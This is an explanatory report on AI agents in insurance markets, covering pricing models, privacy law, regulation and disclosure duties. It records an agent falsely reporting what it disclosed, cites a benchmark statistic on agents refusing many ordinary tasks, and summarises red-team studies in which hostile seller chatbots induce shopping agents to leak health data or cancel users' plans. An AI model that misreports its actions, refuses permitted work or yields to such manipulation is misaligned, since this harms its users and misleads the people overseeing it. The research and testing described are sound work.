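In the *Supplementary appendix to Inverse Selection* (2026), Brunnermeier and colleagues add a rival insurer that doesn't know the correlation and bases its policies on the average. If the rival's offer isn't too generous, customers gain, the informed insurer's expected profit falls, and total welfare rises because people get more cover.

The informed insurer also reveals less, because it must now match what the rival offers to customers who believe they are high-risk. The belief it profits most from creating moves closer to what customers thought at the start, so it can include more findings in the pool. Customers are better off even though they learn less.

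The appendix also covers the case where a regulator makes the insurer publish the correlation. Customers would gain from this too, but total welfare would fall. In the example, the market would move from the last row of the table to the first. The insurer would lose £25 per customer and customers would gain only £17. The £8 difference would be a net loss, because some lower-risk people would get half cover instead of full cover.

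### What an AI agent would do to the insurer's advantage

Brunnermeier and colleagues don't include an AI agent in their model, but one can infer from it that an agent's effect would depend on what the agent can work out.

An agent might know nothing about the correlation but interpret offers much better than its user does. If an insurer suggested that a careless user should expect £500 of claims, the agent could point out that the insurer profits from that belief. With the agent's help, a gullible customer would behave like the rational customer in the main model. The insurer would lose the extra profit it makes from mistaken beliefs, and less of the cover would go to the wrong people.

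A more capable agent might know the correlation itself. Delphi-2M learned how habits and past diagnoses relate to later disease. In Brunnermeier and colleagues' model, only the insurer has this kind of knowledge. If every user had an agent with it, the result would be the same as under forced publication. Careful and careless users would again know which group was riskier, and the insurer would offer the safer group less cover. Adverse selection would return, although users would gain £17 on average.

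An agent could also do something the model leaves out and detect the vulnerability, perhaps from blood tests or months of watch data. Its user would then know whether to expect claims of £100, £200, £500 or £600, while the insurer would know only the averages. The information advantage would pass from the insurer to the customer, and the spread of private risk would be wider than when customers knew only how they lived.

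Agents may struggle to catch up with insurers, who can link credit histories and old applications to decades of deaths among their own policyholders. Published disease models contain nothing comparable. But a company whose agents requested quotes for many thousands of users could compare the prices and estimate how much weight an insurer gave to each fact about an applicant, without access to the insurer's data. A single customer could not do this.

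### American rules on insurers' data and models

American regulators have mostly focused on whether insurers' models discriminate unfairly. In December 2023 the NAIC completed a model bulletin that asks insurers to keep a written programme for governing their use of AI. The bulletin has no force in a state until that state issues its own version.

NAIC's *Life Insurance and Annuities (A) Committee Aug. 15, 2024, Minutes* (2024) record the adoption of separate guidance for regulators who review accelerated underwriting programmes. In *Regulatory Guidance and Considerations* (2024), a draft from that June, NAIC asks them to ensure that the programmes are fair, transparent, safe and secure. InsuranceNewsNet's *Advocate concerned that NAIC accelerated underwriting effort lacks teeth* reports that Lauren Van Buren, a lawyer for Wisconsin's insurance regulator, said neither the guidance nor the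 bulletin was meant to be prescriptive. States can interpret unfair discrimination under their own laws.

Colorado's 2021 statute, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*, prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through external consumer data or models that use it. The Casualty Actuarial Society describes external data as sources, such as credit scores and shopping patterns, that supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors. Judging by that definition, readings from an applicant's watch would probably qualify.

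A Colorado regulation also requires life insurers to set up a formal system for governing these data and models, overseen by the board. The state extended the regulation to car insurance and health plans from 15 October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025).

The regulation also requires insurers to report how they test for unfair discrimination, but Colorado had not set standards for the tests when life insurers were preparing their reports for December 2024. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that insurers can leave out the testing item until the state adopts the standards. For now, Colorado can more easily check whether an insurer has a process for controlling its model than how the model affects applicants.

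In January 2019, New York's Department of Financial Services sent a circular letter telling life insurers to keep information about race, national origin and other protected characteristics out of their algorithms, and to explain why some customers paid more than others. A second letter, in July 2024, covers AI systems as well as external data and also applies to other kinds of insurance.

Swedloff (2020), in *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance*, doubts that the first letter's approach can work. A model that isn't given an applicant's race can still use a combination of permitted facts as a proxy for it. When a price depends on thousands of facts, an explanation of it may have been invented afterwards.

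New York's requirement that insurers give explanations is still the American rule closest to the forced publication in Brunnermeier and colleagues' appendix. An applicant who is told that her credit history raised her premium learns something about how credit relates to mortality. If the model is right, explanations like this would help customers but could also revive some adverse selection. An AI agent that collected explanations from many users could learn far more than any one applicant.

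### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates the models more directly. Its AI Act lists as high-risk any AI system intended to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Insurers may still use such a system, but both the insurer and the developer must meet requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Insurers' obligation to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights starts the same day, according to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026).

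In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explained how the Commission would apply the list. An insurer could not avoid the rules by having a human underwriter approve the model's decisions. A developer can sometimes claim an exemption for a system that does only narrow or preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. A model that predicts an individual's health would seem to do that. The law firm William Fry points out in *High Risk AI in Financial Services* that adding a fraud detector to a pricing model would not avoid the rules either.

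The boundaries are still in dispute. The draft mentions personal pensions, but the industry body PensionsEurope (2026) wants the Commission to remove that reference because the Act refers only to life and health insurance. The draft also deals with long-term care insurance, according to Lehtmets (2026).

Classification depends on what the developer intends the system to do. A consumer AI agent that forecasts its user's health and recommends a policy therefore seems to fall outside this category, even if it uses the same data and makes the same forecast as an insurer's model. The agent could make that forecast without the documentation and monitoring required of an insurer.

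That difference could disappear if the two systems were connected. Under the draft, several AI systems count as one if their combined output materially influences a high-risk decision, and the Commission specifically mentions agentic systems that work through linked actions. If an insurer built a pricing system that took forecasts directly from applicants' agents, it might have to show that those forecasts were accurate, even though another company's software produced them.

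## How could an agent's data reach an insurer, and what would that do to the pool?

An agent that asks insurers for quotes has to tell them something about its user, and it may tell them too much. The agent's data could also reach an insurer through the company that runs the agent. That company could sell the data, lose it to hackers, pass it to a new owner in a bankruptcy, or hand it over under a court order.

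### Five routes to an insurer

There appears to be no public case of an insurer using data from a consumer health agent to price a policy. The table lists the closest precedent for each route.

| Route | Closest precedent | Did an insurer get the data? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent over-shares while shopping for cover | Tests with simulated sellers | No real case known |
| The company sells or shares the data | GoodRx (prescriptions), General Motors (driving) | GoodRx: no. General Motors: yes, car insurers |
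| Hackers steal the data | 23andMe, 2023 | None known |
| The company goes bankrupt | 23andMe, 2025 | No |
| A court orders the company to hand the data over | OpenAI, 2025 | No |

GoodRx is an app that finds discounts on prescription drugs. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Data Privacy*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, fined the company $1.5 million in 2023. GoodRx had promised not to share users' prescriptions and health conditions, but it shared them with Facebook and Google, neither of which is an insurer.

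In January 2025, the FTC alleged that General Motors had collected records of how people drove and sold them to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports car insurers used to set prices and refuse cover. Many drivers did not know this was happening. The data weren't about health, but a health app could sell its users' data to the same kind of agency.

The genetic testing company 23andMe is a precedent for two of the routes, theft and bankruptcy. In 2023 hackers accessed information on about 6.9 million of its customers. In 2025 it went bankrupt, and a non-profit led by one of its founders bought the business along with its customers' genetic data. An insurer that priced with stolen records would take a large legal risk. Buying a bankrupt company's data could be lawful, depending on what the company had promised its customers and what the court allowed.

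Courts can also order AI companies to hand over users' conversations. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for a copyright case. An insurer disputing a claim might ask for one policyholder's conversations, to argue that she knew about a symptom when she applied. This would affect whether the insurer pays the claim, long after it set the premium.

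Over-sharing is probably the route that affects prices most, because the insurer receives the data under the applicant's name while it is deciding what to charge, and it has broken no rule to get them. It is also the only route that researchers can easily test.

### When the seller's software asks for more

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested agents that shop for their users. Each agent could read its user's emails, medical history, finances and calendar, and had to put together a plan by talking to a seller's chatbot. The tasks covered travel, real estate and insurance, with four invented users for each. In the insurance tasks, the agent looked for health, property and travel cover.

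Partway through an otherwise normal conversation, the seller's hostile chatbot would ask for information it didn't need and give a plausible reason for asking. Of the 864 attacks the researchers prepared, 611 sought private data and 253 tried to get the agent to do something its user wouldn't want, such as paying for extras or cancelling an existing plan. Another AI model then checked whether each attack had worked.

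Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model in 2025, disclosed the targeted health data in 96% of the insurance cases and 50% of the real estate cases. The real estate figure has a margin of error of 28 percentage points, but even the top of that range, 78%, is well below 96%. One likely reason for the gap is that health questions sound more normal from an insurer than from a home seller.

When a summary would have been useful enough to the seller, the test counted it as a leak if the agent passed on the raw detail. For example, an agent could say that its user needs cover for regular physiotherapy without giving the injury, the clinic or the dates. Claude Sonnet 4 also gave away details unrelated to insurance in 58% of the attempts to get them.

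More capable models tended to leak more. Across all three subjects, GPT-5 completed 97% of the required parts of its plans and leaked in 85% of the privacy attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 83% and leaked in 38%. The pattern was not consistent, since on the travel tasks Grok 3 completed slightly more than GPT-5 but leaked considerably less.

An agent that resists attempts to make it take harmful actions may still reveal private data. Attempts to make Claude Sonnet 4 act against its user's wishes succeeded only 11% of the time, but attempts to get private data from it succeeded 73% of the time. GPT-5 was vulnerable to both. In the insurance tasks, the type of attack that cancels existing plans succeeded against GPT-5 82% of the time. Losing a life policy this way would be serious for someone who had become ill since buying it.

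These results show what a hostile seller could get from 2025 models, but they don't measure how often agents leak data in ordinary use. The users were invented, and a model simulated their files. The agents did not ask their users to approve anything and could not check whether the seller needed the information it requested. The test also did not cover life, disability or critical illness insurance, where insurers may ask applicants many health questions directly.

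### Leaks without a hostile seller

Tests from 2026 found frequent leaks even without a hostile seller. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduced AgentCIBench, which gives an agent a set of simulated personal apps and an everyday request, such as sending a colleague an update. The agent has to include certain items and leave out others that don't belong in a message to that person.

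On average, the 15 agents leaked in 67.9% of the 117 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both did most of their tasks. GPT-5.4's rate was close to Opus's, at 18.8%, partly because it refused 42% of the tasks. It leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

In one run, a user asked Opus to check a to-do list and tell a colleague what was left on it. The agent sent all 12 items, including plumber and vet errands. The request was vague, and the agent chose the broadest interpretation. "Find me a good deal on life insurance" is at least as vague, and the agent might have a medical record open when it receives that request.

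In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 936 tasks in October. Each agent consisted of a model and the software that lets it use other programs, and both parts affected the results.

| Model and software | Leaked on first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
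| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The last column is relevant to an agent that asks several insurers for quotes, because it could leak data in each conversation. If the runs were independent, a 32.5% chance of a leak in one run would grow to about 86% over five. The actual figure is 46%, which suggests that the same tasks tend to cause leaks each time. But even one leak could reach other insurers, since American life insurers share coded information from applications.

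Both sets of tasks are harder than those in everyday use. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which trial agents leaked data, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked data. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing agents but are poor estimates of how often a real user's data would leak.

A June 2026 study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea came closer to ordinary use. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports how three unnamed models handled 12 routine jobs, such as welcoming a new employee, processing a refund and booking a flight. Each institute built its own test system and ran every job ten times with each model. Depending on the model and the system, the agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety requirements. But they completed only 15% to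 58% of runs both correctly and safely, because a job with many steps offers many chances for a mistake.

None of the 12 jobs involved insurance, but one failure would be troubling there. An agent handling a refund concluded that it mustn't tell the customer about internal warnings on the account, then told the customer anyway and later reported that it hadn't. A user who wants to know what an agent told an insurer should therefore read the messages it sent rather than rely on its summary.

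Agents seem to be more careful with medical information than with most other data. Guo and colleagues found that agents leaked personal preferences 85% of the time and booking details 77% of the time, but broke the rules on health data much less often. This seems inconsistent with the 96% in the earlier insurance test. One explanation is that agents recognise a diagnosis as sensitive and protect it until somebody gives them a reason to share it, which an insurer can easily do. Facts that are less obviously sensitive could also matter to an underwriter. A booking for a diving holiday reveals a risky pastime, and a calendar entry may reveal a hospital appointment.

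### What reduced the leaks

Simple instructions greatly reduced leaks. Goel and Gurevych tested three on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first told the agent to read only what the task required, the second gave it a short checklist for deciding what to share, and the third made it state, before writing anything, who the recipient was and what that person should know. Leaks fell from 52% of attempted tasks to between 16% and 19%. The agents also did the tasks better. With the third instruction, they included everything they were supposed to in 86% of cases, up from 63%.

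A separate filter that removed private details from the finished message cut leaks further but worked less well overall. It had no information about the task and deleted so much that only 23% of the messages still contained everything they needed.

For insurance, the equivalent would be an agent that lists what a quote requires, perhaps age, smoking and the amount of cover, and sends nothing else until its user agrees. Nobody seems to have tested this. The instructions worked when no one was pressing the agent for more data, so they might work less well against a seller's chatbot that keeps giving reasons to share it.

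### Why American medical privacy law often doesn't apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds only healthcare providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the contractors they hire, although many Americans assume it protects their medical information wherever it goes. HIPAA requires a pharmacy to protect a customer's list of prescriptions but does not protect the same list in a discount app, as the Petrie-Flom Center explains.

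HIPAA stops protecting a copy of a hospital record once the patient requests and receives it, according to *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* (Johnson, 2026). So HIPAA usually doesn't cover the copy a user connects to ChatGPT. It probably still covers an assistant that a clinic runs for its own patients, like Amazon's for One Medical. Life insurers are not health plans, so HIPAA doesn't govern what they do with the records they receive.

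A federal rule published in November 2026 will make it easier for people to use their own health data, and will also move more of those data to companies that HIPAA doesn't bind. The rule cuts the time providers have to answer a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15, and makes transfers to personal health apps free (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). Providers must comply by 19 July 2027 (Gayed, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, 2026).

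Companies not covered by HIPAA are subject to a mix of state laws and, in some cases, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. The FTC can also act against a company that deceives its customers, as it did when GoodRx broke a promise to them. An app that clearly disclosed in its privacy policy that it shared data with insurers would be harder to accuse of deception.

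Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 goes further. It protects health data held by companies outside HIPAA, and Wilson Sonsini's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Sweeping Health Privacy Bill* compares the main federal proposal to it. Under the Act, a company needs a user's consent to share such data for anything beyond the service the user asked for, and a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. These rules would make it hard to sell data quietly to an insurer. They may do less to prevent over-sharing, because a user who asks an agent to find insurance has arguably asked it to send insurers some health information, though it is unclear how much.

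The gap is largely American, because data protection law in the European Union and Britain covers health data no matter who holds it. The question of what a user agreed to when sending an agent to shop arises there too.

### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026) would close part of the gap. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the bill in November 2025. The Senate's health committee approved it 22 to 0 in July 2026 and sent this version to the full Senate on 4 August. Neither chamber has passed it, according to IFEBP's list of actions on the bill. IFEBP is an association for people who manage employee benefits.

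The bill would set few rules directly. According to the Senate HELP Committee's summary, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, it would require the health department to write privacy and security rules modelled on HIPAA for health apps, wearables and similar products. A company that obtained someone's medical records through that person's HIPAA right of access would have to warn them that HIPAA no longer applied, and get their authorisation before selling the records. Stricter state laws would generally remain in force.

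The department would have 18 months after the bill became law to write the main rules, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a blog post from the health data company Sahha. Johnson expects it could be years before anyone enforces them. Sahha also points out that the committee removed a requirement that would have applied without waiting for the department. Before collecting wellness data such as step counts, apps would have had to tell users that HIPAA didn't cover that data. Another proposal, from June 2026, would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*, 2026).

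These privacy laws and bills mostly govern the company that holds the data. Whether an insurer may use the data it receives depends mainly on insurance law, which in some states, such as Colorado, limits the use of external data.

### What a leak does to prices

Return to the market with two types of buyer, each with wealth of 100 (in thousands of pounds). A fifth of them have a 30% chance of losing 64, and the rest have a 10% chance. Nobody knows who is who, so everyone pays 8.96 for full cover. A leak now lets insurers identify half of the high-risk buyers. Those buyers must pay 19.20, their own fair price. The remaining 90% of the market consists of all the low-risk buyers and the other half of the high-risk ones, and their price falls:

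64 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3) ÷ 0.9 = 7.82

Each exposed buyer pays 10.24 more and everyone else pays about 1.14 less. Total premiums stay the same because the leak does not change anyone's chance of a loss.

High-risk buyers whose data stayed private benefit most. They save 1.14, as low-risk buyers do, but they now pay 7.82 for cover that costs insurers 19.20 to provide. Two people with the same illness could pay very different prices only because one person's agent shared more data.

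The shared price also protected people from paying more if they got bad news about their health. After the leak, they keep that protection only while the news stays private. For a person who doesn't yet know their risk type, the added risk of being reclassified is equivalent to losing about £34. If insurers refused to cover the exposed buyers instead of charging them more, the equivalent loss would be about £390.

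### When a leak reduces adverse selection

The same leak can help if buyers already know their own risk. Suppose agents have told them, and insurers sell only full cover. A low-risk buyer will pay at most 7.84, so at a price of 8.96 all the low-risk buyers leave, and the high-risk buyers who remain have to pay 19.20. With the leak, buyers who aren't exposed would pay 7.82, which is just low enough for the low-risk buyers to return.

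Nobody loses from the leak in this case. The exposed buyers were already paying 19.20, the other high-risk buyers save 11.38, and the low-risk buyers are insured again at a price they're barely willing to pay.

If insurers can also offer partial cover, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, the leak changes nothing. High-risk buyers get full cover at 19.20 whether or not insurers can identify them. Insurers still can't identify half of them, so they must keep limiting low-risk buyers to 10.7 of cover. The table shows the guaranteed wealth each person would accept in place of their position, before and after the leak.

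| Market before the leak | Exposed high-risk buyer | Hidden high-risk buyer | Low-risk buyer | Before learning one's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows their risk and all pay 8.96 | 91.04 → 80.80 | 91.04 → 92.18 | 91.04 → 92.18 | 91.04 → 91.01 |
| Buyers know, and low-risk buyers have left | 80.80 → 80.80 | 80.80 → 92.18 | 92.16 → 92.18 | 89.83 → 91.01 |
| Buyers know, with separate policies | 80.80 → 80.80 | 80.80 → 80.80 | 92.68 → 92.68 | 90.24 → 90.24 |

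A leak therefore does the most harm where high- and low-risk buyers still pay the same price. It does little further harm to exposed buyers if insurers already price high and low risks separately.

The result in the second row depends on the size of the leak. If insurers identified only 40% of the high-risk buyers, the price for everyone else would be 8.07, the low-risk buyers would stay away and nobody's position would change. Even if the leak were large enough to bring the low-risk buyers in, a rival could lure them away again with slightly less cover at a lower price. The result in the third row could also fail. If insurers identified much more than half of the high-risk buyers, those still hidden would make up less than a tenth of the remaining market, and Rothschild and Stiglitz's model would have no stable set of policies.

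### How large a leak is likely?

Nobody has measured what share of high-risk applicants insurers could identify through leaks from agents. It would be roughly:

share identified = share who apply through an agent × chance that the agent reveals the risk × chance that the insurer uses it

With invented figures of 30%, 50% and 100%, insurers would identify 15% of the high-risk buyers. In the market where everyone pays 8.96, the price for everyone else would then fall only to 8.64, a discount of less than 4%, but each exposed buyer would still pay 10.24 more than before. Small leaks are therefore easy to overlook, because only a few people pay much more and everyone else pays slightly less.

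A leak also matters less if the insurer could already see the same facts, or if the user doesn't need more cover and already has a policy that the insurer can't reprice individually.

These examples assume that only bad news leaks, but an agent that sends a whole medical file may reveal good news too. Suppose no buyer knows their own risk type, and insurers receive complete files on a random half of all buyers. The low-risk buyers in that half would pay 6.40 and the high-risk ones 19.20. Everyone else would still pay 8.96, because their mix of risks would be the same as before. Low-risk buyers whose files had leaked would gain, and once they realised this, they would have a reason to send their files on purpose.

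## What must an applicant's agent tell an insurer, and can it stay silent?

Applicants have a reason to share health data with insurers when it is favorable and to withhold it when it is not. How much unfavorable data they are allowed to withhold depends mostly on what the insurer asked and what they knew. An AI agent complicates this because it can hold information about its user's health that the user has never read.

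### When an insurer can undo a policy

An American life insurer that discovers a false answer on an application may be able to rescind the policy, treating it as though it had never existed. The insurer normally has to show that the answer was a material misrepresentation, a false statement that affected its decision to offer cover or the price it charged. In Virginia, the insurer can go to court to rescind, or wait and use the false answer as a defence when someone sues over an unpaid claim (Sands Anderson, *Primer on Material Misrepresentations*, 2017).

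Santos (2020), in *Material Misrepresentations in Life Insurance Policy Application Justified Rescission by Insurer*, describes a New Mexico pecan farmer who bought a $15 million life policy and died of colon cancer about five months later. While investigating the claim, the insurer found that he had not disclosed his history of alcohol and tobacco use, and a court upheld its rescission of the policy. States differ on whether a false answer must be related to the loss to justify rescission. Cozen O'Connor's *State by State Rescission Standards* reports that Arkansas's supreme court decided in 1988 that no connection was required. The legislature amended the statute the next year, and courts there have disagreed on the question since.

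Most states give insurers two years to contest a policy, according to Mark Hughes, a legal writer. The standard clause counts only time while the insured person is alive, so a family can't defeat the insurer by waiting until the two years have passed before suing. The Texas statute in FindLaw's *Misrepresentation in Application for Life Insurance* lets an insurer rescind even after two years if it proves that the misrepresentation was both material and intentional.

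A family that knew nothing about an applicant's lie can also lose the payout. *Rescission of Insurance Policies* quotes a federal appeals court's 1991 explanation that applicants would have every incentive to lie if the only penalty were a smaller payout.

In Britain, insurers sometimes just reduce the payout, but only for careless mistakes. The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 ("the 2012 Act") requires applicants to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation. Before it took effect in April 2013, they had to volunteer anything material, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Duties of disclosure in consumer insurance*. Australia adopted a similar duty of reasonable care in October 2021, according to DAC Beachcroft's *New duty on consumers to take reasonable care in Australia* (2021).

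The insurer has a remedy only if the applicant failed to take reasonable care and the insurer would otherwise have refused cover or offered different terms.

| The applicant's mistake | What the insurer would have done | What it owes on a £50,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Made despite reasonable care | Anything | £50,000 |
| Careless | Charged £600 | £25,000 |
| Careless | Refused cover | A refund of premiums |
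| Deliberate or reckless | Refused cover or changed the terms | Usually nothing, not even a refund |

In the second row, the applicant paid half the correct premium, so the insurer pays half the claim.

A British applicant's agent can therefore stay silent on matters the insurer hasn't asked about, but it can't give an incomplete answer to a question the insurer has asked. An incomplete statement can be a misrepresentation even if it is literally true, according to CMS's *Consumer Insurance Act 2012* (2023). If a form asks for all heart tests in the past five years, an agent that lists two normal results and omits an abnormal one has misled the insurer.

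### When the agent knows and the user doesn't

Suppose a woman's watch sends months of readings to her agent. The agent works out that she may have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke, and saves a note that she never reads. A month later she asks the agent to find critical illness cover and fill in the application form.

The applicant can truthfully answer "no" if the form asks whether a doctor has diagnosed a heart condition, regardless of what is in the note. If the form asks whether she is aware of any irregular heartbeat, the answer depends on whether the agent's knowledge counts as hers.

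Under settled law, what a human representative knows about the matter they are handling usually counts as known to the person they act for. Without this rule, people could avoid inconvenient knowledge by sending someone else to deal with the insurer. There are exceptions, such as when the representative is secretly working against that person.

This rule probably doesn't cover software, which is not a legal person. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents don't qualify, and quotes an authoritative 2006 summary of American law that excludes computer programs. A court would have to extend the rule by analogy to attribute the agent's knowledge to the woman.

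The best reason to do so is that users could otherwise profit from their own ignorance. The woman could tell her agent to study her records, buy cover to match what it found and never explain why. She could then answer every question honestly, and the insurer would face the same adverse selection as if she had read the note.

An agent's lack of a human mind also does not rule out attribution. Jones Walker, a law firm, summarises an argument by Gervais and Nay that courts have long attributed knowledge and intent to corporations, which have no minds either. Courts infer intent from conduct, and could do the same when software acts.

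However, the rule for human representatives rests partly on their duty to pass on what they learn. A broker who hides a warning from a client usually breaches that duty. Software owes no such duty in its own right, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to disclosure and loyalty when designing agents. *AI agent agency* adds that comparing software to human representatives may lead consumers to assume it owes them loyalty when it doesn't.

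An agent may make thousands of guesses about its user's health, and many will be wrong. ChatGPT, for example, once gave the same man's heart health grades ranging from F to B. If every saved guess counted as the user's knowledge, an insurer looking for a reason to refuse a claim could probably find one among them.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* argues that an agent is only a tool. If so, a false statement it writes on the form is the woman's own. But that doesn't show what she knew, because people don't know everything their devices record.

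The test under the 2012 Act is whether the applicant took reasonable care, so a British court might not need to decide whether software can know anything. The court presumes that she had the knowledge of a reasonable consumer unless someone shows otherwise. She might well have been careless if she ignored an urgent alert from her agent, but a note she had no reason to look for is much weaker evidence against her. The court may also consider whether a representative was acting for her, though the Act doesn't specify whether that should make it stricter or more lenient.

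For consumer insurance, the 2012 Act also abolished the rule that a representative arranging cover had to disclose material facts. It did not change the general law on when a representative's acts bind the person they represent. If these rules extended to software by analogy, the agent would have no separate duty to volunteer its forecast, but the user could still lose her cover if the agent gave false answers.

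The position changes if the agent works for the insurer. Under the 2012 Act, a representative whom the insurer has expressly authorised to collect information from the applicant counts as the insurer's agent. If the same reasoning applied to software, a user who mentioned palpitations to an insurer's chatbot would have told the insurer. Software that promises impartial advice, or charges its user a fee, looks more like the user's agent.

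Insurers face a similar problem with their own software. Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?* (2026) warns that AI could widen what the law treats insurers as knowing. If an insurer's model could have spotted a risk in the insurer's own files, the insurer might then struggle to object that nobody disclosed it.

A user who loses her cover because of the agent's mistake may want to sue the company that provides the agent. The closest precedent in Hinshaw's *California Insurance Agent Who Improperly Completed Insurance Application Liable to Insured* involves a broker who put wrong information on a construction company's application. When the insurer tried to rescind the policy, the court allowed the construction company to pursue the broker for breach of contract and negligence. The broker had agreed to help complete the form correctly, whereas an AI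 company may promise much less in its terms.

An agent could avoid most of these disputes by showing its user every answer before submitting the form, along with anything in its memory that bears on the question. The user would then have to disclose that information to the insurer or lie about it. She would also learn of a possible illness at a time she hadn't chosen, perhaps without a doctor to explain it.

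### Chat records in claims disputes

When an insurer disputes a claim, the agent's records may show what its user knew. *From Novelty to Evidence*, a guide by Tyson & Mendes, an American law firm that defends insurers, explains how to get those records. In the firm's view, conversations with a chatbot have none of the legal privilege that protects conversations with a lawyer. The guide recommends asking the claimant for conversations on specific topics and dates, because courts are likely to resist a demand for someone's entire chat history.

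The firm also supplies a prompt for claimants to enter into their own chatbots, which asks for a list of every conversation about subjects such as symptoms, diagnosis and treatment, with the user's questions quoted. An agent that complied would be searching its user's history on the other side's behalf.

Getting the messages from the AI company is harder. The federal Stored Communications Act generally bars providers of communication services from disclosing message contents in response to a civil subpoena. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* notes that a court has applied the statute to Facebook and MySpace messages, and argues that it may well cover chatbots.

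Courts have started to protect some conversations with AI. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (June 2026) describes a New York state judge's decision to quash a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were preparation for a lawsuit. A Texas court reached a similar conclusion and rejected a federal judge's contrary reasoning, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). But the court ordered the plaintiff to reveal which case documents they had given ChatGPT.

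Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* explains that this protection covers conversations that took place because of litigation. A user who asked about chest pain six months before applying for life insurance was not preparing for a lawsuit, so the protection probably wouldn't apply. In the US, such a conversation would matter most during the two-year contestable period. After that, an insurer in a state like Texas would have to prove intent, and a conversation about how to word a misleading answer could prove it.

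The record could also help the user by showing that the agent never displayed its note about atrial fibrillation, which would support her claim that she didn't know. Policyholders can sometimes demand the insurer's records too. The National Law Review discusses a case in which a court allowed questions about whether an insurer's AI had replaced doctors' judgement in deciding claims.

There appears to be no public case in which an insurer rescinded a policy because of a chat record. A Washington Post review found chatbot evidence of any kind in only 12 published cases over two years, TechSpot reported in August 2026. In March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a woman's attempt to reopen a disability claim she had settled two years earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* and Insurance Business' *Nippon Life challenges OpenAI over role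 in settled claim*. That dispute concerns ChatGPT's legal advice rather than anything she told it about her health.

### How silence becomes expensive

Keeping data private can cost users money, even if the law allows it. In disclosure unravelling, low-risk people reveal their data, insurers start to treat silence as a sign of high risk, and others then have to reveal their data too. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, credits the idea to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who developed it independently.

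The five buyers from the premium spiral, whose expected claims run from £100 to £500, can now each prove their risk to the insurer. We assume that all five will buy cover at any of the prices below, and that the insurer charges everyone who stays silent that group's average expected claims.

| Buyer | Price after revealing | Price if this buyer and everyone riskier stay silent | Saving from revealing |
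|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £100 | £300 | £200 |
| Ben | £200 | £350 | £150 |
| Cara | £300 | £400 | £100 |
| Dev | £400 | £450 | £50 |
| Eve | £500 | £500 | £0 |

At first everyone stays silent and pays £300. If proof is free, Ann reveals her risk and pays £100. The average for the other four rises to £350, so Ben reveals his. The premium for those still silent rises to £400, so Cara reveals hers, and then to £450, so Dev does too. Eve gains nothing by revealing her risk, but staying silent doesn't help her either, because the insurer knows that only she has a reason to do so.

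Now suppose that proving one's risk costs £60. Ann, Ben and Cara still prove theirs, but Dev would spend £60 to save £50. He and Eve stay silent and pay £450 each.

Cara pays £300 for insurance and £60 to prove her risk, which is £60 more than she paid when everyone was silent. Nobody forced her to disclose, but once Ann and Ben had done so, silence would have cost her £400. Ann, Ben and Cara spend £180 on proof, while total premiums stay at £1,500.

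The outcome also depends on what insurers assume about applicants who stay silent. If they expected only Eve to stay silent, they would charge silent applicants £500. Dev would then pay £60 to get the £400 price, leaving only Eve silent, as the insurers had assumed.

If applicants could prove their health risks for free, the resulting unravelling would end pooling, but it would also prevent the premium spiral that left Ann, Ben and Cara uninsured.

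### Why agents could speed it up

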